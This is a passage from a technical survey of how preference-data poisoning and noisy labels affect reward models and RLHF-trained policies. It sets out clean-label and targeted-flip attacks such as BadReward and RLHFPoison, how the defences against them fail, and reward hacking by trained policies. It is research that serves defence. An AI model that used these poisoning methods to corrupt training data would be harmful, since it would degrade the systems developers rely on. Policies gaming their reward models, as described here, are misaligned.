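Some attacks flip no labels. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, describe BadReward, an attack on models that generate images from text. The attacker slightly alters an image so that it looks normal to people but resembles a different concept in the features that a reward model uses. Annotators honestly prefer this image to a worse one, and the reward model learns to favour the hidden concept.

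With 2% poisoned pairs, the share of test pairs in which one reward model preferred fruit pictures containing strawberries rose from 55.5% to 100%. In a blind study, three annotators judged each of 120 pairs. They preferred the altered image in 91.67% of pairs and flagged only 0.83% as anomalous. The labels are the ones honest annotators would give, so methods that look for flipped labels do not address this attack, and relabelling would mostly confirm the existing labels.

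Duan and colleagues tested two detectors that use a reward model trained on clean data, which a developer with a poisoned file might not have. One flags pairs in which the preferred image has a low score, and the other flags pairs with a low margin. The first had an area under the curve of 0.657 and the second 0.670. This is the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they caught 8.6% and 4.5% of the poisoned pairs, respectively.

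In a file of 10,000 pairs with 200 poisoned ones, the first detector would catch about 17 of the poisoned pairs and also flag 490 clean ones. Removing every flagged pair would lower the poisoned share only from 2% to 1.9%. The best of the four other detectors, which measured how unusual the preferred image's features were, had an area of 0.808 and caught 23.8% of the poisoned pairs, which would still leave 1.6% of the data poisoned. Duan and colleagues varied the poisoned share for the strawberry example in a version where the attacker also controlled the labels. Poisoning 1.5% of the data was enough to produce the largest average shift in scores.

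### Bounded and noise-corrected losses

Label smoothing, the unbiased loss and the symmetric losses all assume that flips are independent of a comparison's content. An attacker who chooses which comparisons to flip breaks this assumption. Capping the gradient weight doesn't require the assumption, but it has little effect on a flip with a small reward gap. For example, with λ = 0.5, R3M lowers the weight of a flip at m = −0.2 only from 0.55 to 0.50.

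The most relevant recent test is the Stanford Human Preferences experiment by Yang and colleagues, which used DPO with a log-linear policy. One baseline was Dr. DPO, the variant for noisy comparisons that also appeared in the GAPO experiments, which gives less weight to comparisons with high losses. At the setting they used, it minimises the negative logarithm of the average of σ(m). Because σ(m) = 1 − σ(−m), this has the same solution as minimising the average sigmoid loss, so the experiment is also evidence about bounded, symmetric losses. The table shows how far each policy diverged from the clean policy when 30% of labels were flipped.

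| Loss | Random flips | Top-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Unbiased, ε = 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Both robust losses made the two attacks more damaging. Yang and colleagues explain that once training fits the flipped labels, the correct comparisons that contradict them have high losses, so Dr. DPO reduces their weight. The unbiased loss fails because, at ε = 0.3, it adds a constant pull of 0.75 towards every observed label. After random flips, the average of these pulls still points in the right direction, but the targeted attack had turned the average towards the attacker's goal. The parameters ended 31 units from the clean solution under ordinary DPO and 54 to 58 units away under the two robust losses, which is farther than the attacker's target, at about 40 units.

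The Dr. DPO figures warrant some caution. Yang and colleagues report almost no divergence for Dr. DPO on clean data, but a loss of this form should produce a noticeably different solution from ordinary DPO.

WDPO and KLDPO withstood the targeted attack best. WDPO penalises movement away from the starting model, while KLDPO gives more weight to comparisons with high losses, which Dr. DPO down-weights. Both ended closer to the clean policy than ordinary DPO did under the top-impact attack, but further from it under random flips.

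Nobody appears to have published a test of these losses against targeted flips in a neural reward model that trains all its layers.

### Trimming

Trimming by loss assumes that wrong labels fit worse than correct ones. Besides the *RLHFPoison* test, the main evidence comes from *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which attacked explicit Bradley–Terry reward models to raise or lower the scores of particular outcomes. With LLaMA-7B and safety comparisons, flipping 0.3% of the labels gave a success rate of nearly 100%.

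Three defences made no significant difference in that setting. One removed comparisons with unusually high losses, and another removed those with unusual features. The third, ALIBI, adds noise to the labels and then estimates the true ones statistically. ALIBI worked better on product recommendations with 10% of the labels flipped, where it lowered the success rate from 100% to about 60% for attacks that promoted a product and about 40% for attacks that demoted one. It also helped with two of three simulated robots. Removing high-loss comparisons did about as well as ALIBI on Atari games, but had little effect on the robots or recommendations.

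Trimming by potential influence avoids the assumption about loss, but it works only if the attack concentrates on high-impact pairs. Without a penalty, Trim-K also did worse than ordinary DPO against the targeted attack.

### Peer selection

Co-teaching and collaborative reward modeling assume that wrong labels stand out early and that two models make different mistakes. A flip with a small gap does not stand out to either model. Suppose a model ranks 30% of a batch wrongly and the filter drops the 20% with the highest losses. The third of the wrongly ranked comparisons with the smallest gaps will remain, probably including a flip at m = −0.2. If the second model also gives the two responses similar scores, its selection adds no protection.

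*PoisonBench* (2025) poisoned the preference data of 22 language models and found that larger models were not always more resistant.

No 2025 or 2026 study appears to have tested co-teaching, TREND or collaborative reward modeling against flips chosen by an attacker. The results for these methods cover random flips, natural errors and the mistakes of AI judges.

### Reweighting and trusted labels

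Margin-based weights have the same weakness as loss filters. RE-PO instead assumes that an annotator's average reliability indicates how far to trust each label. An annotator who labels honestly 95% of the time and deliberately flips the rest would have an estimated reliability of about 0.95. If the model gives one of those flips a probability of 0.5, RE-PO gives it a weight of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, compared with 0.50 under the ordinary loss, so the flip keeps 90% of its influence.

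The GAPO experiments come closest to testing reweighting by margin stability against targeted flips, but they chose which comparisons to flip with a fixed rule based on length rather than simulating an attacker. No published test of RE-PO uses flips chosen by an attacker.

Trusted labels can provide outside information, but a small random sample may not reveal a small attack. If an attacker flips 300 of 100,000 labels, a random 5% sample contains about 15 of them, along with about 750 ordinary errors if the natural error rate is 15%. The attack would hardly change the estimated error rate unless all the flips concerned one subject that the developer had checked separately.

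Detection is easier when the developer knows what to look for. When Min and colleagues searched for their length-based and flattering flips, which made up 6.56% and 4.17% of the labels, influence functions outperformed every baseline detector. But they had built each validation set for one known bias, so the same search might miss an attack with a different aim.

### Limiting what an attacker can change

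*Best-of-Venom* reports that poisoned preferences were difficult to detect, but that the attack was less effective when the reward model and the language model learned from separate data. In the attack's standard setting, the language model learned what to write from the same poisoned responses that the reward model learned to score highly.

Wu and colleagues recommend using many annotators and taking a majority vote on each comparison. They note that only 70 people labelled the safety dataset they attacked, so four malicious annotators could control nearly 6% of it. If three annotators were randomly assigned to each comparison, about 0.7% of comparisons would have two or more of those four, and about 16% would have exactly one. Majority voting protects clear comparisons much better than close ones, because when the two honest annotators are each equally likely to choose either response,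 one malicious vote raises the attacker's chance of getting the desired label from 50% to 75%.

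## Effects on the trained policy

A reward model is used to train a policy, so a robust method should ultimately be judged by whether the policy gives better answers. Held-out accuracy is only a partial substitute. Randomly flipped labels can leave the reward model's ranking of responses intact and still change how far training moves the policy. A reward model error that is too rare to affect accuracy can also come to dominate the policy's answers.

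### How flips change the policy's odds

The optimal policy under the KL penalty is the starting model reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score and β is the penalty coefficient. A score gap of d between two responses therefore multiplies the starting model's odds of producing the higher-scoring one over the other by exp(d/β).

Suppose 95% of people prefer one of two responses. With correct labels, the reward model learns a reward gap of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and at β = 1 the policy's odds of giving the better response rise by a factor of 19. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, only 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of them favour the better response. The gap shrinks to 1.21 and the factor to 3.35. If the starting model gave the two responses equally often, the trained policy gives the better one 77% of the time instead of 95%.

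The ranking is still correct, which is all that the policy-improvement theorem for symmetric losses requires, but the policy improves much less. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score, would perform just as well because it uses only the ranking.

A developer could try to compensate by lowering β to 1.21/2.94 = 0.41. This restores the factor of 19 for this pair but not for others, because flips shrink wide gaps more than narrow ones. The table gives the factor by which the odds rise.

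| People who prefer the better response | No flips, β = 1 | 20% flips, β = 1 | 20% flips, β = 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 95% | 19 | 3.3 | 19 |
| 99% | 99 | 3.9 | 27 |

With 20% flips and β = 1, the factor cannot exceed 4, because even a unanimous preference appears in only 80% of the labels. The lower β exaggerates weak preferences but still understates the strongest ones.

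Robust methods change the gap as well. The next table returns to the 95% preference, with β = 1 and unlimited data.

| Training | Learned gap | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, no flips | 2.94 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary loss, 20% flips | 1.21 | 3.3 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| R3M, λ = 0.5 | 1.74 | 5.7 |
| Unbiased loss, ε = 0.2 | 2.94 | 19.0 |
| Trimming the worst 20% | 3.25 | 25.7 |

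Changing the loss can therefore act like changing β. If an experiment uses the same β for every loss, a higher win rate may mean only that one policy moved further from the starting model. The same arithmetic applies to DPO, whose margin is a gap in implicit reward. Developers often rescale reward scores to a standard spread before reinforcement learning. This cancels uniform shrinkage but not the unequal shrinkage in the first table.

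### Why accuracy is an incomplete guide

Held-out accuracy counts every test pair equally, but policy training shifts the policy toward the responses with the highest scores. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's responses has a harmful feature that the reward model overrates by 7 points, and that all responses would otherwise score the same. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a harmful response by exp(7), or about 1,100, so 52% of the trained policy's responses are harmful. The same error could lower accuracy on random pairs by at most 0.2 percentage points, because only about 1 pair in 500 contains such a response. If the reward model had underrated the feature by 7 points instead, the error would have done the policy almost no harm.

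A policy can get worse while its reward model's accuracy looks normal, as happened in *RLHFPoison*, where harmful answers became more common after loss filtering.

Policy training also changes which responses the reward model scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They used an existing reward model as the true reward and relabelled UltraFeedback with it. They then trained five explicit reward models on different mixtures of the dataset's responses and responses sampled from the policy they planned to train, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model that was hard to learn from, by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order.

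The table includes the reward variance, which measures how much the scores of the policy's own responses to a prompt vary. All the reward models were put on the same scale before the variance was measured.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
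| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

A standard benchmark would rate the third model above the first, although the third is worse at judging the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like the third were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores without giving better answers.

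After one epoch of reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation depends partly on including the squeezed model, and the experiment compared only a few reward models, so the exact values matter little. For the first couple of epochs, a learned reward model improved the policy faster than the true reward did. With longer training, the gain from learned reward models levelled off sooner than the gain from the true reward and could reverse.

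### Do flattened rewards slow learning?

Razin and colleagues attribute their results to the shape of the training objective. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce, the gradient is small and the policy hardly changes. They prove that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to the variance of these scores to the power −1/3.

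In the 95% example, flips shrink the reward gap by a factor of 2.4. If every gap shrank this much, the reward variance would fall by a factor of 5.9 and the minimum training time would rise by a factor of 1.8. Flattened rewards can therefore slow learning when the developer uses the raw scores.

Rescaling makes the outcome harder to predict. The gap for a 60% preference is 9% as wide as the gap for a 99% preference without flips, and 18% as wide with 20% flips, so narrow gaps make up more of the total spread after rescaling. A policy's responses to one prompt are often similar in quality, so flips could even raise the rescaled variance among them. This is an inference, because Razin and colleagues varied the training responses, not the error rate.

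High variance in a reward model's scores doesn't guarantee a good policy. Among four public reward models, training with the one that had the highest variance raised its own scores the most, but the model was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match. Which of the four worked best also depended on the starting policy, so a developer has to test a robust reward model with the policy it will train.

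### Policies trained with flipped labels

Zhang and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter reward models on dialogue comparisons, one with 30% of the labels flipped at random, and used each to train a policy with PPO. A separate reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, scored the policies' answers. The policy trained with the clean reward model improved consistently and reached a final win rate of 74.3%. The other policy's score declined late in training, and its final win rate was 48.7%.

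The policy trained on flipped labels also moved further from its starting model. Smaller gaps between scores would, on their own, have kept it closer. In the 95% example with two equally likely responses, the KL divergence from the starting model falls from 0.49 with clean labels to 0.15 with 20% flips. The reward model may have memorised flips and given some responses scores that were too high, which the policy then exploited. Rescaling could also have restored the size of the scores without restoring their accuracy.

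Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on three halves of HH-RLHF, without adding flips. These were the high-loss "non-robust" half described earlier, a "robust" half with the lowest average loss, and an "ambiguous" half whose loss varied most, which overlapped with the other two. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each resulting policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Comparisons used | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss |
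|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 40.7 / 37.7 / 21.6 | 64.3 / 18.0 / 17.7 |
| All | 32.0 / 43.0 / 25.0 | 40.3 / 39.0 / 20.7 |
| Non-robust half | 20.3 / 49.7 / 30.0 | 34.0 / 46.0 / 20.0 |
| Ambiguous half | 25.3 / 27.3 / 47.4 | 23.3 / 58.7 / 18.0 |

The robust half gave a better policy than the full dataset, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the original data include harmful comparisons. However, this low-loss half also contains the easiest comparisons, whose consistent labels should produce wider score gaps and therefore a stronger training signal for the policy. The other two halves could have done poorly partly because they had less data, which training on a random half would have tested. The policy from the non-robust half still won more often than it lost on harmlessness, so that half didn't simply teach the reverse of what people prefer.

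Zhang and colleagues report that PPO policies trained with reward models from their collaborative method gave better answers than those trained with other reward models, in both dialogue and summarisation. They also applied the method to DPO and compared the policies directly on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, and MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the collaborative policy's wins minus its losses, in percentage points.

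| Opponent (DPO) | Arena-Hard: 0% / 20% / 40% flips | MT-Bench: 0% / 20% / 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | +6 / +17 / +37 | +19 / +21 / +52 |
| Label smoothing | +46 / +50 / +66 | +57 / +62 / +35 |
| Unbiased loss | +5 / +9 / +27 | +25 / +4 / +29 |
| ROPO | +6 / +23 / +38 | +22 / +21 / +35 |

On Arena-Hard, the lead over every opponent grew with the share of flipped comparisons. This is better evidence of protection against flips than the reward-model results on HH-RLHF, where the lead did not grow. The MT-Bench results are less regular, as expected with so few prompts. Label smoothing lost heavily even without added flips, perhaps because it kept the score gaps small and the policy close to its starting point.

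Ordinary DPO lost little performance on prompts like those in its training data. With 20% of comparisons flipped, its win rate (counting a tie as half a win) fell from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness. Across three tasks and three flip rates, the collaborative method averaged 76.3%, 4.7 points above the best baseline, the unbiased loss.

### R3M in robot control and language generation

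Bukharin and colleagues used explicit reward models and PPO in their robot experiments. The table gives some of their results as a share of the return earned by policies trained with the true reward. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Robot and label errors | Ordinary loss | R3M |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, stochastic (τ = 3) | 0.79 ± 0.31 | 0.89 ± 0.12 |
| Ant, stochastic (τ = 2) | 0.67 ± 0.34 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
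| Hopper, stochastic (τ = 2) | 0.41 ± 0.23 | 0.65 ± 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah, strongest myopic noise | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.11 |
| Ant, clearest 12.5% flipped | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.82 ± 0.07 |
| HalfCheetah, clearest 6.25% flipped | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.07 |

In the three stochastic settings, R3M raised the average and narrowed the spread between runs, so part of its benefit may come from preventing occasional failures. Training alternated between the reward model and the policy, as in RIME and TREND. A bad reward model can lead the policy to produce uninformative movements, and the next comparisons come from those movements, so an early error can spoil a whole run.

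These experiments had no KL penalty, so multiplying every reward by the same positive number would leave the best policy unchanged. R3M's advantage therefore cannot come only from widening all the reward gaps by the same factor.

In their language experiments, Bukharin and colleagues used DPO, where wider gaps could contribute to the result. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers to 800 prompts with the starting model's. On dialogue, R3M had a win rate of 64.1%, compared with 59.9% for ordinary DPO. DPO with dropout, a common guard against memorisation, reached 61.9%, and SLiC-HF, another way of training a policy directly on comparisons, reached 62.3%, although neither method models wrong labels. On summaries, R3M scored 62.1%, slightly below the simple filter's 62.6%, but the filter took twice as much computation. When the researchers flipped labels at random, R3M stayed ahead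 of DPO on both tasks, and its lead on summaries grew.

### A Bayesian reward model for comparison

Some researchers try to make the reward model less sensitive to bad labels without changing the loss for suspicious comparisons or removing them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes each response with a list of non-negative factors θ and scores it as θ · Φ, where Φ is a shared list of non-negative weights. The model learns probability distributions for both lists instead of fixed values, and a penalty pushes most entries towards zero. This is meant to keep the score from depending on many weak cues, such as length and formatting.

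The method improved explicit reward models trained on noisy labels. With 25% of 40,000 labels flipped, it raised RewardBench accuracy from 61.1% to 67.6% for one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 67.5% to 80.6% for a newer one. Without added flips, the gains were 8.0 and 4.0 points. Only the newer model gained more with flips than without, so resistance to flips may explain the gain for that model but not for the older one.

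The PPO experiments used a different reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on carefully curated comparisons without added label flips, so they don't show how the method affects a policy when labels are noisy. Duan and colleagues trained two policies and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities. Based on the individual benchmark scores, the policies gained an average of 7.5 and 0.2 points over their starting models. Duan and colleagues report gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points because they give the starting models' averages as 62.8 and 55.7, when the individual scores average 67.5 and 62.1.

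Two benchmarks account for nearly all of the first gain. One of them, the trivia test TriviaQA, rose from 32.6% to 72.0%. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts. More plausibly, the model changed how it formatted its answers. For the second policy, four of the five competing methods had a higher average.

Other tests were more favourable. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the first policy's answers in 50% of cases and the starting model's in 22%. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and preferred the trained policy in 51% of their judgements and the starting model in 31%. These comparisons show that PPO with this reward model helped, but they don't show that PPO with an ordinary reward model would have helped less.

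Best-of-N sampling gave more direct evidence on reward hacking. Duan and colleagues generated up to 405 responses per prompt and used each reward model to select one. For the newer Gemma model, the ordinary reward model gave its own selections the highest scores, but a separate reward model rated those selections lowest and the Bayesian model's selections highest. Again, the training labels contained no added flips.

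### How policy quality falls as noise rises

Gao and colleagues ran DPO experiments on summaries and dialogue with noise rates up to 50%. The trained policies still beat the starting model more than half the time with 45% noise, and fell below half only when the labels were completely random. At the same noise rate, random flips did about as much harm as errors concentrated on close pairs.

A stronger KL penalty did not reduce the damage and sometimes made it worse, which is unsurprising because it limits good changes as well as bad ones. Filtering helped with some kinds of noise. Gao and colleagues removed pairs whose two responses had similar true scores, regardless of which response the label favoured. This removed many errors when they were concentrated on close pairs, and the policies improved despite losing more than half of the data. It didn't help with random flips, which are equally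 common among close and clear pairs. The filter also used the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

The damage was small at low noise and grew quickly above 40%. By contrast, the bound of Mandal and colleagues for linear rewards rises almost in proportion to the corruption rate, because an adversary's errors don't average out. A later result on dataset size suggests why random flips behave differently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model, M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K can raise the true reward by at most about

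σ√(2·min{K, log(pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a prompt. The benefit of more comparisons therefore grows very slowly, so losing some of the information in them should cost little.

As shown earlier, learning from labels with random flips can require 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. 100,000 comparisons are then equivalent to about 36,000 clean ones at 20% flips, 4,000 at 40% and only 40 at 49%. If the gain is proportional to √log M, it falls by 5%, 15% and 43% respectively. This rough calculation leaves out p and memorisation, but the gain still declines slowly and then rapidly, which is the same pattern as before.

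Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each to choose among up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The largest gain in true reward was nearly linear in √log M, even when the labels were drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which made 33.6% of them differ from the noiseless labels. The result may not extend to other kinds of corruption, because these errors fall mostly on close pairs and the ordinary loss already allows for them. The researchers also chose among existing responses instead of training a policy.

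### Comparing policies fairly

Different losses produce different score gaps, so a fair test compares policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model. A developer can train policies with several values of β for each reward model and plot their quality against their divergence. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached the same true reward at a lower divergence, an advantage that a comparison at a single β could hide. The plot should cover several divergences, because a reward model trained on fewer or noisier comparisons may improve the policy at first and worsen it later. It should also include late training, when the quality of Zhang and colleagues' noisy policy fell.

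Best-of-N sampling is a useful first check because it takes less compute than training a policy. Its KL divergence from the original policy is usually calculated as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.84 for N = 16. It can reveal responses that the reward model overrates, but not flattened rewards, because it picks the highest-scoring response regardless of the size of the gaps between scores.

Both stages of training need several random seeds, because a different reward model can produce a different policy even when the labels are the same. Sampling more answers from one policy doesn't measure this variation. Using more prompts reduces the margin of error, which for a win rate near 50% is about 14 percentage points with 50 prompts, 6 with 300 and 3.5 with 800. The ordinary loss should get as many tuning attempts as the robust method.

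The judge used to evaluate the policy should be independent of the reward model. If both were trained on similar data, they may both overrate long or confident answers, and the policy will appear to improve by producing them. People can check a sample of the judge's decisions, and maths or coding problems with known answers can be scored without a judge.

An overall win rate can also hide the failures that matter most. If an attack affects a subject that makes up 2% of the test prompts, it can change the overall win rate by at most 2 points, even if every answer on that subject gets worse. Reporting results by topic would reveal this. Hard prompts should also be reported separately, because a filter may have removed the comparisons that taught the reward model to judge answers to them, while results on easy prompts stay good.
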